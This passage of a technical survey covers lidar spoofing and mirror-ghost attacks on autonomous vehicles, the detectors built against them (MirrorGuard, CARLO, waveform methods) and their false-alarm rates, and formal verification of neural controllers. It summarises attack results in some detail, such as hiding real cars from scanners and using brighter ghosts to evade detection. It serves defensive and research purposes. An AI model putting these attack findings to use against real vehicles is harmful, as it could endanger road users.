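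Ikeda and colleagues also used a threshold to label the false returns in *Ghost-FWL*. A point counts as a ghost if it is more than half a metre from a map of the real surfaces and lies in a hand-marked region where reflections are possible. Ghosts are so rare in the recorded signal that the training loss weights them 7,000 times as heavily as background noise.

Like the racing car's denoiser, Ikeda and colleagues' network removes corruption from the deployed system's measurements, but it uses the full record of light received along each ray and does not rely on a known layout. In three places that were not in the training data, it found 75.1% of the ghost echoes. In a separate test with a pedestrian detector, it cut the share of ghosts that the detector mistook for people from 67.9% to 1.3%.

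The ghost detector worked much better when trained on a wider variety of scenes. Without pretraining on unlabelled recordings, it found 70.4% of the ghost echoes after training on seven scenes, but only 40.3% after training on four. The racing-car networks learned from a single hallway. The ghost detector also processes only about two full scans a second, which is too slow for a car that steers ten times a second. Even a faster version could not replace the denoiser, because a lost ray leaves no echo to classify.

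## Representing and detecting spoofed sensor returns

The classifier for natural reflections predicts lost rays from recordings of past drives, but such recordings cannot predict what an attacker will do, because the attacker chooses where and when to act. Engineers therefore replace the learned noise model with a set of allowed changes to the scan and try to prove that the system is safe under all of them. If the set is too large to prove this, a detector that rejects some corrupted scans can reduce the number of changes the proof must cover. Recent detectors catch most of the attacks in their own tests, but there is little evidence of how often they raise false alarms, especially in bad weather.

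### From a learned pattern to a set

Suppose no ray failed near the inner corner of the racing car's hallway in any of the 115 recorded drives. The classifier will then predict clean scans there, so a proof that uses the classifier will not cover an attacker who corrupts them.

A set of allowed changes needs no recordings, only a limit on what the attacker can change. Suppose the attacker can give any three adjacent rays of the 21 any reading from zero to five metres. If y is the clean scan, the allowed scans are

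A(y) = { y′ : for some i from 1 to 19, y′_j = y_j for every ray j outside {i, i+1, i+2}, and 0 ≤ y′_j ≤ 5 for every ray j inside it }

The first block is rays 1 to 3 and the last is rays 19 to 21, so there are 19 cases. In each case, the verifier replaces three readings with the interval from 0 to 5 and computes the range of possible steering angles. If the three rays need not be adjacent, there are 21 × 20 × 19 / 6 = 1,330 cases. Attacks on one or two rays need no extra cases, because a ray in the block may keep its clean reading.

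Requiring the rays to be adjacent is reasonable for one attacker in one place, but not for several attackers in different places. The limit of three rays may also be too low. The rays are 11.5 degrees apart, so three span 23 degrees. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an attacker replaced nearly all the points across 80 degrees, which would cover up to seven of the car's rays. A block of seven has only 15 possible positions but gives the attacker a third of the scan, so the number of cases is a poor measure of the attacker's strength.

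The cases also multiply over time if the attacker can choose a new block for each of the 70 commands in a seven-second drive. The verifier can avoid this by merging the 19 steering ranges into one after every step, but the result is looser. If the merged range runs from hard left to hard right, the proof will fail. This could happen with the racing car, since deleting five rays was enough to make its controllers crash the car.

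### What attacks do to the data

For verification, what matters about an attack is its effect on the readings:

| Effect | What the scan contains | Allowed reading for each affected ray |
|---|---|---|
| Added points | An object that is not there | Up to the clean distance if the scanner reports the nearest echo; any distance if it reports the strongest |
| Removed points | A gap where a real object stands | The clean distance or the maximum range |
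| Mirror-made ghost | A copy of a real object behind the mirror | Any distance beyond the mirror, up to the maximum range |
| Saturation | Random distances | Any distance |
| Drift in localisation | False shapes that mislead the position estimate | As for added points, with a limit on the resulting position error |

The number of fake points that researchers can add to a lidar scan has grown quickly. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack that fakes a vehicle five to eight metres ahead, which can make a fast-moving car brake hard. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, put the number of added points at 140 in that work, 4,200 in a 2023 study and 16,000 in a 2025 study. A proof that assumes an attacker can add at most 140 points would therefore not cover the 2025 attack.

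Much of the early work used a single older scanner. For *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024), Takami Sato and colleagues tested nine scanner models from older and newer generations and three types of object detector (a network that draws boxes around vehicles and people). Newer scanners vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern, originally to avoid interference from other scanners. The team could add objects of a chosen shape only to scans from first-generation models, but it hid five real cars from newer ones, according to Newswise's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology Vulnerable to Road Object Spoofing and Vanishing Attacks*. Engineers modelling attacks on a newer scanner may therefore be able to leave out added objects of a chosen shape, but they should still include removed points.

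Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, extended the physical tests to vehicles driving at 60 km/h. Their attack removed 97 to 100% of the points in sectors 10 to 40 degrees wide, and 90% in sectors of 50 or 60 degrees. They also tested removal on a vehicle with a complete driving system, at night on a private road, but only at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that the attack can remove points at 60 km/h than of how a vehicle would respond at that speed.

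A mirror can create a ghost object that a detector scores as highly as a real one. When Bouferroum and colleagues ran an object detector on recordings of real mirrors, its highest score for the ghost was 0.705, about the same as the median for real objects. The detector labelled the ghost a car in only 13 of 216 scans. But driving software also stops for obstacles that it cannot identify, and with the largest mirror the ghost lay in the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans. In simulation, the vehicle stopped in all 20 attack drives. In five more drives, a car following the vehicle hit it every time.

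A saturation attack floods the receiver with light, so the scanner reports a random distance for most rays. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, used a real scanner to measure the attack's effect on three object detectors. In scenes with a stationary scanner, the detectors' scores fell from 44–67 out of 100 to almost zero.

False points can also mislead software that estimates a vehicle's position by matching each scan to earlier ones. In simulations by Nagata and colleagues, an attack caused a position error of at least three metres in 87% of trials, compared with 23% for an older attack. They note that an error of 0.29 metres can take a car out of its lane. In a real indoor test, the attack's success rate was close to 100% against three programs, but this rate comes from running each program 100 times on the same recordings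 with different random seeds, not from 100 separate attacks.

### Twelve attacks on nine object detectors

ATLAS measures how well modern object detectors perform when points are added or removed. Zhang, Panse and colleagues started from 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each and made twelve attacked versions of each drive. The resulting set has more than 460,000 scans, but its variety is limited because these are twelve versions of the same 38,000 or so scans. Each drive alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 attacked ones, or 3.2 seconds of each.

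Six versions add a vehicle, using between 100 and 1,000 points copied from scans of real cars. The false vehicle either keeps a fixed distance from the car or stands still on the road. The attack succeeds if the detector draws a box that closely matches the false vehicle. The other six remove points from a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle, at the rates Sato and colleagues measured. These attacks succeed if no box closely matches the vehicle. This criterion would also count vehicles the detector misses without any attack, so the success rates for these attacks may be somewhat too high.

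Added vehicles fooled the detectors in 7 to 54% of cases, and removal succeeded in 50 to 100%. The table shows six of the nine detectors, with clean scores out of 100. The added vehicle is stationary and has 500 to 1,000 points.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean score | Added vehicle accepted | Vehicle lost, 20° sector | Vehicle lost, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
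| LoGoNet (also uses a camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The attack does less harm in the wider sector because it leaves 10% of the points in place, and the best detectors can find about half of the vehicles from those points.

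Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors with better clean scores resist removal better but accept more false vehicles. The number of scans a detector uses seems to explain this pattern better than its clean score does. DSVT has almost the same clean score as the two best detectors, but it uses one scan and behaves like the other single-scan models. CenterPoint-4f has a much lower clean score but behaves more like the multi-scan models. Another suspected cause is a common training method that pastes objects from one scan into another, which may teach networks to accept inserted shapes. Training the same detector with and without pasted objects would test this.

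Adding false vehicles barely changes standard accuracy scores. MSF-8f accepted 54% of them, yet its score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. Filtering out low-confidence detections would not solve the problem, because most detectors assigned a confidence above 0.7 to at least a fifth of the false vehicles they accepted.

All of these attacks are simulated, and Zhang, Panse and colleagues have yet to check the ranking of the detectors with real spoofing equipment.

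### From false points to an accident

An object detector's mistake does not always change how the vehicle drives. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and traces how each attack's errors could spread through a vehicle's software. For each attack, two experts independently drew a graph of the errors and the conditions under which one leads to the next, then settled their differences, so the graphs reflect expert judgment rather than measurements.

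For an attack to work, the false or missing object usually has to be close to the vehicle's path, but close objects are the hardest to fake because a scanner records them in more detail. The error generally has to last for several scans, because tracking software tolerates an occasional miss. It usually also has to survive sensor fusion, which combines LiDAR with cameras or radar. The review found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against fusion.

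These conditions suggest that many published success rates overstate the danger to a complete vehicle. But sensor fusion alone is not a reliable defence. LoGoNet, which combines LiDAR with a camera, still lost the target vehicle in 68 to 100% of the removal attacks in ATLAS. Tracking can also make an attack more harmful. In a simulated test in the review, changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, so the software stopped predicting the car's path.

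### Spoofing detectors and the facts they use

A spoofing detector looks for something that is true of real objects and hard for an attacker to imitate.

**Occlusion and free space.** A solid car blocks the laser, so if many rays pass through a supposed car and return from the road behind it, the car is probably false. CARLO, the detector from the 2020 paper, checks for this using a single scan and the boxes from an object detector. It suits the attacks of its time because a false car made of 140 points lets many rays through. A false car made of thousands of points leaves fewer gaps, and mirror ghosts leave almost none because the mirror itself blocks the view behind it. Bouferroum and colleagues tested CARLO on recordings of real mirrors, and it missed all 191 ghosts.

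Detectors can check for consistency over time, because real objects do not flicker or jump between scans. ADoPT, a detector that Cho and colleagues published in 2023, compares consecutive scans and flags groups of points that do not persist plausibly. It missed all 191 mirror ghosts, which move as smoothly as the objects they copy. The false vehicles in ATLAS would also be hard to detect, since they keep their shape for 3.2 seconds. Any detector of this kind also has trouble when an object first appears, because a real pedestrian stepping out from behind a van has no history in earlier scans, just like a newly spoofed object.

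**Mirror geometry.** MirrorGuard, the detector by Bouferroum and colleagues, needs only the distance, direction and brightness of each return, plus the vehicle's own position. It works in four steps:

1. It looks for flat, upright surfaces at least three times as bright as other returns at a similar distance.
2. It finds groups of points that appear to lie behind such a surface. If the surface is opaque, no direct ray could have reached them.
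3. It checks whether these points are unusually dark, because light loses strength each time it reflects off the mirror. The real ghosts were only about 15% as bright as their surroundings.
4. It removes the points if the evidence persists, normally over at least four scans.

On nine recordings of real mirrors, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the ghost points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were part of a ghost. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. The recordings all come from one site, at about 8 km/h. In simulated drives at 35 km/h, it missed two ghosts that were visible in only three scans. Checking also delays suspicious points by 0.73 seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 km/h travels 6.1 metres.

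The method of Yoshida and colleagues, like the ghost detector of Ikeda and colleagues, uses the full record of light along each ray (the waveform), which most scanners discard. Many scanners fire several rays at once. An attacker's light reaches all of their receivers together and produces the same pulses in each, whereas real echoes depend on what each ray hits. A network labels every moment in the record as background, real echo or attack. The system then deletes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the strongest remaining echo.

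In attacks on a real scanner, the method recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the scanner was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. Comparing receivers is clearly important, since in simulation the method recovered 86% of points when five rays fired together but only 68% when each fired alone. Its main weakness is that it needs raw waveforms from the scanner. The main results also don't include a false-alarm rate, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest running the method only after a separate detector has identified an attack.

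Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's motion without sensing its surroundings, so false laser points cannot affect them. Nagata and colleagues compare the direction and speed estimated from LiDAR with those from inertial sensors, and raise an alarm if a weighted sum of the two differences exceeds a threshold. In simulation, the detector caught 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. After an alarm, the vehicle relies on inertial sensors alone, and their position error grows with time.

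### False alarms in ordinary driving

A scanner that runs at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A detector that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them will raise 36 an hour. If a vehicle meets one attack in every 1,000 hours of driving, it will get 36,000 false alarms for each real attack, even if the detector never misses one. The vehicle therefore cannot make an emergency stop at every alarm.

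The share of alarms that are correct in a test can therefore be misleading. If half of the moments in Nagata and colleagues' test were attacks, their figures would imply false alarms in about 4% of normal moments. At that rate, nearly every alarm would be false on a road where attacks are rare.

Waiting for three alarms in a row before issuing a warning reduces false warnings, but by much less than it would if errors on different frames were independent. Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second, with a 0.001 chance of a false alarm on each. If errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, which gives one false warning in about 28,000 hours. But whatever causes an error in one frame, such as a bank of fog, is usually still there in the next. If the chance of another false alarm right after the first is 50%, the 36 false alarms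 an hour form 18 runs, a quarter of which last at least three frames. That gives 4.5 false warnings an hour, about 125,000 times as many as under independence.

An hourly average also doesn't show when the false alarms occur. If they all fall in the 2% of driving time with fog, the detector gives a false alarm on 5% of foggy frames, or one every two seconds. The driving system would then treat its LiDAR as unreliable just when fog also degrades the camera images.

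None of the main tests of the three recent detectors included fog, rain or snow. Bouferroum and colleagues explicitly leave weather out of scope, and Nagata and colleagues used simulations and an indoor test. Weather could affect each type of detector differently:

- Fog droplets and snowflakes return some rays and let others pass, so they can look like a sparse false object to an occlusion test.
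- Falling snow changes from scan to scan and would fail a simple test of consistency over time.
- Mirror-like reflections from a wet road could be mistaken for an attack.
- Fog close to the scanner sends similar echoes to neighbouring receivers, which could weaken the cue that the waveform method uses.

Bad weather also makes attacks harder, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues note, so the proportion of false alarms could rise for two reasons.

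Even the clear-weather evidence is limited. MirrorGuard removed no object-height points from the vehicle's path in two public city drives without an attack, but these total only 459 scans, or 46 seconds. If scans were independent, this result would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 0.65% per scan, or 234 an hour. MirrorGuard also removed nothing in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack, but a simulator contains only the reflections its designers put in.

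### Passing faults and attackers who know the detector

Control engineers had already studied how to tell an attack from a temporary fault, such as a satellite receiver losing its signal in a tunnel. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (2015), Park, Ivanov and colleagues consider several sensors that measure the same quantity. Each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value, and its fault model allows at most e of any w consecutive intervals to miss that value.

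If two sensors report intervals that do not overlap, at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose each sensor is allowed two wrong readings in 20. Normal faults can then explain at most four disagreements in a window of 20, so a fifth means at least one sensor has exceeded the limit in its fault model. The method treats this as an attack. It does not depend on how often attacks occur or what they look like, but it needs a second sensor, which the racing car lacks.

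The result can be no more reliable than the fault model. A long stretch of fog can exceed the model's allowance and look like an attack. Engineers can raise the allowance to cover fog, but an attacker can then use the larger allowance. Similarly, according to the review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, newer defences can exploit an attacker's imprecision only if its effects are distinguishable from normal variation.

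An attacker who knows the rule can corrupt two readings in every 20 without causing an alarm. But the rule still limits the damage, and the proof can use this limit. Suppose the racing car had a second sensor and a detector that guaranteed at most two corrupted scans in any 20. The verifier would have to consider 190 pairs of scans, with 19 choices of three adjacent rays in each scan, or 190 × 19 × 19 = 68,590 cases. Without the detector, there would be 19^20 cases, or about 4 × 10^25. At top speed, two wrong commands in a row affect about half a metre of driving. The car probably wouldn't crash in the middle of the hallway, but it might beside a wall.

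A measured detection rate provides no such limit. MirrorGuard's 96.3% is an average over the ghosts in nine recordings, and an attacker can choose a ghost that is harder to detect. When Bouferroum and colleagues made the recorded ghosts about twice as bright, the share of points removed fell to 89.3%, and in simulation it fell from 98.7% to 81.6%. With the darkness test switched off, brightness has no effect, but the rates stay at about 89% and 80%. In a simulated drive, the vehicle still did not stop for the brighter ghost, so the missed points did no harm there. To use the detector in a proof, engineers would need to know every ghost it can miss and show that the vehicle is safe with each one.

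An attacker can also try to exploit the detector itself. In one simulated test, a pedestrian stood next to a mirror ghost, and MirrorGuard removed up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's points along with the ghost, which is probably too few to hide a person. A detector that discards the whole scan would be easier to exploit, because an attacker could blind the vehicle by setting off the alarm. The set of allowed changes therefore has to include what the system does after an alarm, whether true or false.

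## Proving safety across the modelled noise

Once engineers have a noise model, they can try to prove that the system is safe at every severity the model allows. For a single image with one varying severity, today's verifiers can finish within minutes, but with four varying quantities they may leave most cases undecided. Verifying a whole drive is even harder, because the verifier must repeat the calculation at every step and its errors build up. Researchers have completed such proofs for a few simulated tasks and for one turn of the racing car, though some of the proofs took years of computing time.

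### One image, one severity

The wildfire detector that Refaeli and colleagues study compares two infrared frames of 25 × 25 pixels, or 1,250 numbers in all. A verifier could let every pixel vary slightly, but most of the resulting images would look like nothing the sensor produces. Refaeli and colleagues instead put an extra layer in front of the detector:

L(s) = b + s × t

Here b is a real background, t is the pattern of light that a fire adds to the later frame, and s is the fire's intensity. The new layer and the detector form one network whose only input is s, so the verifier searches over s instead of 1,250 pixels. For blur, the trained blur network, which has four inputs, replaces this layer.

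The simplest way to check such a network is to pass a range of inputs through it, layer by layer. Suppose s runs from 1 to 2 and the added layer gives one pixel the brightness p = 0.2 + 0.3s, which lies between 0.5 and 0.8. A tiny detector then calculates a score from two units:

h₁ = max(0, 4p − 1), h₂ = max(0, 2p − 1), score = h₁ − h₂

The range of p puts h₁ between 1 and 2.2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. These ranges alone guarantee only that the score is at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If an alarm requires a score of 0.9, the proof fails, even though the true score is 2p, which never falls below 1. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at p = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which occurs at p = 0.8.

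Cutting the range of intensities into pieces fixes this:

| Intensity s | Smallest h₁ | Largest h₂ | Score is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.125 | 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 1.125 to 1.25 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Modern verifiers use a better method, linear bound propagation, which tracks how each unit depends on the input. Both units stay positive here, so the verifier can subtract 2p − 1 from 4p − 1 and get exactly 2p, without any cuts. The method is less exact for a unit whose input z could be positive or negative, because max(0, z) bends at zero. The verifier then encloses the function between straight lines. If z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which is 0.75 too high at z = 0. When the lines are too loose, the verifier can treat negative and positive z as separate cases or cut the input range.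 α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Refaeli and colleagues use, combines linear bounds with such splits.

### Stronger fires and blurred fires

Refaeli and colleagues first checked whether making a fire up to twice as intense could reduce the detector's confidence below its starting value. The property to prove is that f(L(s)) is at least f(L(1)) for every s from 1 to 2, where f is the detector's score. Both sides are equal at s = 1, so even a slightly loose bound there makes the proof fail. In the small example, linear bounds prove the property immediately, but cutting the interval into smaller pieces never would, because the piece that starts at s = 1 always gives a bound slightly below 1.

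They then checked whether the score stays above the alarm threshold for every blur, position and intensity in the allowed ranges.

| Check | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Average time, proved | Average time, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger fire | 1,134 | 877 | 0 | 3.9 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Blurred fire | 548 | 212 | 1,251 | 2.2 hours | 44 seconds |

A stronger fire lowered the detector's confidence in 44% of cases. Even a tiny drop far above the alarm threshold counts as a failure, so the detector would not necessarily miss 44% of strong fires. Refaeli and colleagues report the number of failures but not the size of the drops. The result is still a useful warning about a detector that is already part of an operational system, and the team uses the counterexamples to choose new training data.

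The 212 blur failures are more serious, because in each the score falls below the alarm threshold. Refaeli and colleagues had used random testing to set the lowest intensity in the range at a level where the detector performed satisfactorily, but the verifier found failures at or above that level. Since the blur network only approximates the manufacturer's function, engineers should recalculate each failure with the exact function before they retrain the detector.

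The timeouts make up 62% of the blur cases, each after four hours on a graphics processor. Counterexamples usually turned up within a minute, so many of the undecided cases may be true but hard to prove. The paper gives an average time of 2,188 seconds over all cases, but this counts every timeout as zero. If each counts as four hours, the average is about 3.1 hours. (The paper also gives the number of blur cases as both 1,698 and 2,011. The outcomes add up to 2,011.)

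### Shifts without a physical parameter

The wildfire sensor's blur has parameters that an engineer can name. For changes that have none, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generator G on pairs of clean and changed images. The generator takes a clean image x and a list of hidden numbers, and the proof covers every image in the set

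S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Two other networks output μ(x), the typical hidden numbers for this image, and σ(x), their spread. The limit δ sets how far the hidden numbers z may be from μ(x). As with the wildfire detector, the verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network and checks that the label stays correct for every z within this limit.

Image generators often end in sigmoid functions, S-shaped curves that keep each pixel between 0 and 1. Straight lines enclose these curves loosely. For inputs from −2 to 2, a standard pair allows any value from 0.33 to 0.67 at zero, where the sigmoid equals 0.5. The verifier may therefore find a counterexample that relies on a pixel value the generator cannot produce. Wu and colleagues then add a bent line that passes through the true point and excludes the false one, and run the verifier again. They refine only the pixels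 involved in a false counterexample, which keeps the problem small. For one pair of fog and classifier networks, this modestly raised the average provable δ, from 0.273 to 0.287, but increased the average time from 34 to 141 seconds.

The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified small photographs they could certify within 20 minutes each:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
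| Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, so fog may not be the hardest change even though it appears to be. The same δ can produce a mild change in one generator and a severe one in another. An image may also be uncertified because the verifier timed out.

Another test by Wu and colleagues shows what certification adds to ordinary testing. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits in several ways and tested them on slanted digits from a generator. Two training methods led to almost the same accuracy, 79.5% and 78.7%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 73.8% of images for one and only 37.0% for the other. Training on the generator's images raised the certified share to 86.6%. Slanted digits have since become a standard problem for verifiers and appear in *The Fifth International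 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

### From one image to a whole drive

To verify a drive, the verifier computes a reachable set for each step, a region that contains every state the modelled car could be in at that time. It repeats the same calculation:

1. Take the current set of states, beginning with all allowed starting states.
2. Enclose every measurement that the environment and noise models could produce from these states.
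3. Enclose every command that the controller could give in response.
4. Enclose every state that the car could reach under those commands.
5. Check the new set against the unsafe region, then return to step 1.

Simple ranges are too imprecise for this task. Suppose x is a car's distance from the centre line, somewhere between −1 and 1 metre, and each command u = −0.5x moves the car halfway back. After one step, the car is within 0.5 metres of the line. But a verifier that stores only ranges adds a position between −1 and 1 to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, and gets a range that extends 1.5 metres to either side. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the line, while the computed range extends about 58 metres to either side.

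The calculation no longer reflects that a car on the left always steers right. A Taylor model preserves this relationship by storing each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out. If the car starts at c, its position is c − 0.5c = 0.5c after one step and exactly c/1,024 after ten.

Real controllers are not linear, so some error remains. For example, a Taylor model can replace tanh(c) with c − c³/3. The difference is at most 0.095 if c lies between −1 and 1, and at most 0.004 if c lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Halving the range makes the error about 25 times smaller, so it helps to cut the starting set into many pieces and verify each one separately.

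The remaining errors grow over time because each step adds a new interval to the previous one, and a larger set makes the next polynomial less accurate. A controller that steers the car back towards a safe path counteracts this growth, while a long drive or a sensitive controller makes it worse.

### Verisig and branches

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to apply Taylor models to a neural network and a vehicle with the same software. Their method uses the fact that the sigmoid function σ solves a simple differential equation. For a fixed input x, define g(t) = σ(tx). Then

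dg/dt = x g (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(x)

A program can therefore calculate a neuron's output by starting at 0.5 and following this equation for one unit of artificial time. A similar equation exists for tanh. Each layer of the network adds another interval of artificial time. Flow*, an existing program that encloses the solutions of differential equations with Taylor models, can then process the network as if it were part of the car's motion. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

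Ivanov and colleagues tested this on mountain car with a controller that received the car's exact position and speed. They divided the range of starting points into pieces between 0.005 and 0.03 wide, because the controller acts very differently from different starting points. The twelve successful proofs took three hours in total. Pieces at both ends of the range took longer, since the car could hit the left end of the track, where its motion changes abruptly. When only some of the states in a set reach that end of the track, the proof splits into two branches.

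The racing car's lost-ray classifier causes branches in the same way. Suppose it marks a ray as lost when its output exceeds 0.5, and its output for the current set of poses lies between 0.42 and 0.57. Some poses then produce the clean reading, say 2.5 metres, and others produce 5 metres. A single range from 2.5 to 5 metres would cover both, but it might make the range of steering angles too wide to prove anything, so the verifier follows each case separately. If one new ray were uncertain at each of ten steps, there would be 1,024 branches. Thin slices limit the number of branches because a small set of poses rarely falls on both sides of a cut-off.

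### Mountain car and racing car with noise

Waite and colleagues used Verisig to prove that both of their systems are safe with noise. They ran the sub-intervals in parallel and, if one had not finished after 24 hours, cut it into five and started again. The total times below come from multiplying the number of sub-intervals by the average time:

| System | Starting range | Noise | Sub-intervals | Average time | Total |
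|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −0.59 to −0.4 | Contrast 0.3 to 2 | 816 | 13.4 hours | 1.3 years |
| Mountain car | −0.59 to −0.4 | Blur 0 to 0.3 | 2,057 | 17.4 hours | 4.1 years |
| Mountain car | −0.55 to −0.4 | Contrast 0.5 to 2, blur 0 to 0.15 | 1,272 | 17.1 hours | 2.5 years |
| Racing car, first turn | 0.2 metres wide | Lost rays | 8,236 | 3.0 hours (10,733 seconds) | 2.8 years |

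With contrast changes, the mountain car proof took about 3,700 times as much computation as the 2018 proof, which covered the same starting positions with the same controller. The new loop contains networks that draw the image, degrade it and estimate the position from it. For the combined noise, Waite and colleagues shortened the starting range, partly because the controller performs less well near −0.59.

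The racing car's slices were mostly 0.025 millimetres wide, 200 times thinner than the five-millimetre slices of the earlier proofs without noise. A 95-core server could in principle finish all of them in about 11 days. The slices cover the whole 20-centimetre strip, so nobody has to place the car this precisely. But the proof fixes the other starting values exactly, with the car nine metres from the far wall and pointing straight down the hallway. It does not cover a car that starts out pointing half a degree to one side. If covering one degree of heading took 100 slices, the total processor time would rise from 2.8 to about 280 years.

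It is less clear what the mountain car proofs assume about noise that changes during a run. Waite and colleagues write that they cut both the starting range and the noise range into sub-intervals of 0.00025, but the number of pieces fits cuts to the starting range alone. That range is 0.19 wide, which gives 760 pieces, and 14 restarts adding four each would bring the total to 816. Cutting the noise range for contrast just as finely would have produced more than five million pieces. Each proof therefore seems to cover the whole noise range at once.

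Waite and colleagues don't make clear whether the severity can vary from one step to the next. The general equations give δ a time index, which would allow it to vary, but the detailed equations for mountain car drop the index without explanation. The cautious reading is that the proofs cover any constant severity in the range, such as a run with contrast 0.5 throughout, but not a run in which contrast drops from 2 to 0.3 halfway up the hill. This matters most for motion blur, which increases with speed, because the mountain car has to speed up and slow down to reach the top. Proofs for each constant severity don't cover varying severity, because a change in severity could produce a sequence of commands that no constant severity would.

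### The braking benchmark

A simulated emergency braking task shows how much verifiers have improved since then. A car approaching a stationary obstacle estimates its distance from a camera image 20 times a second and must brake in time. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a 100 × 100 grid. They tried to prove for each cell that every car starting in it stops before the obstacle.

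They started with a method that rounds the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. This greatly overestimates how far the car can travel when it moves only a small fraction of a cell per step. For example, a car 60 metres from an obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one step. But the cells are 60 centimetres long, so part of the set crosses into the next cell, and rounding up adds that whole cell to the set. After about a hundred steps, the set reaches the obstacle and the verifier can't rule out a collision, even though the car would actually stop within about three centimetres.

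Cai and colleagues treated the image generator, controller and car as a single network, so that the verifier keeps the link between position and braking. They also joined two or three time steps into one larger network, so that the verifier rounds less often. The verifier still proved no cells safe with one step at a time, but it proved 384 with two steps and 2,669 with three. Simulation found crashes in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 (38.7%) undecided.

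When Cai and colleagues reduced the control rate from 20 to 10 commands a second, the car became slightly less safe, with 1.7% more crash cells. Yet the share of undecided cells fell to 7.4%, because the car moved further between roundings. At 5 commands a second, it fell to 3.5%. (A table in the appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20.)

The two changes worked better for the taxiing aircraft of Katz and colleagues, which moves five metres between commands. The older method had already proved that the aircraft settles near the centre line, but estimated only loosely where. The new method shrank the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240. On a coarser grid, which leaves less room for error, only the two-step version could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. On the original grid, the two-step version took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for the one-step version.

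### Five analyses for each cell

Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells of the gray braking task by applying several methods in turn, from cheap to expensive:

- **Falsification** simulates 5,000 random starts in each cell, with random inputs to the image generator. One confirmed crash marks the whole cell as unsafe, even if other starts in it are safe.
- **Forward analysis** computes reachable sets step by step. It proves a cell safe if the highest possible speed reaches zero before the lowest possible distance does.
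- **Refinement** first adjusts the slopes of the lines that enclose each network unit. It then cuts the cell into as many as 36 smaller ones (144 in three difficult cases), all of which must pass.
- **Symbolic analysis** joins several steps into one large calculation, as Cai and colleagues do.
- **Backward analysis** starts from the crash and encloses all the states that could lead to it. The verifier carries the forward set part of the way, then shows that it contains none of these states.

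| Outcome | Gray images | Color images |
|---|---|---|
| Crash found by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved by refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

The gray task took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of them on cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Akinwande and colleagues compare this with 374 GPU-hours for the older method, but Cai and colleagues report that figure for the easier version of the task, with 10 commands a second. Symbolic analysis contributed almost nothing, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet found out why. They do not rule out rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

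These totals make the task look harder than it is, because in much of the grid the controller doesn't determine whether a cell is safe. In this model, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second even with no braking command, and by 7.93 with full braking. A car at speed v therefore stops within about v²/(2 × 2.53) metres, whatever the camera shows. At 10 metres per second, that is about 20 metres. By this calculation, roughly 3,770 cells are safe with any controller, more than the 2,669 that the three-step method proved safe. In about 3,310 others, at least one starting state leads to a crash even with full braking.

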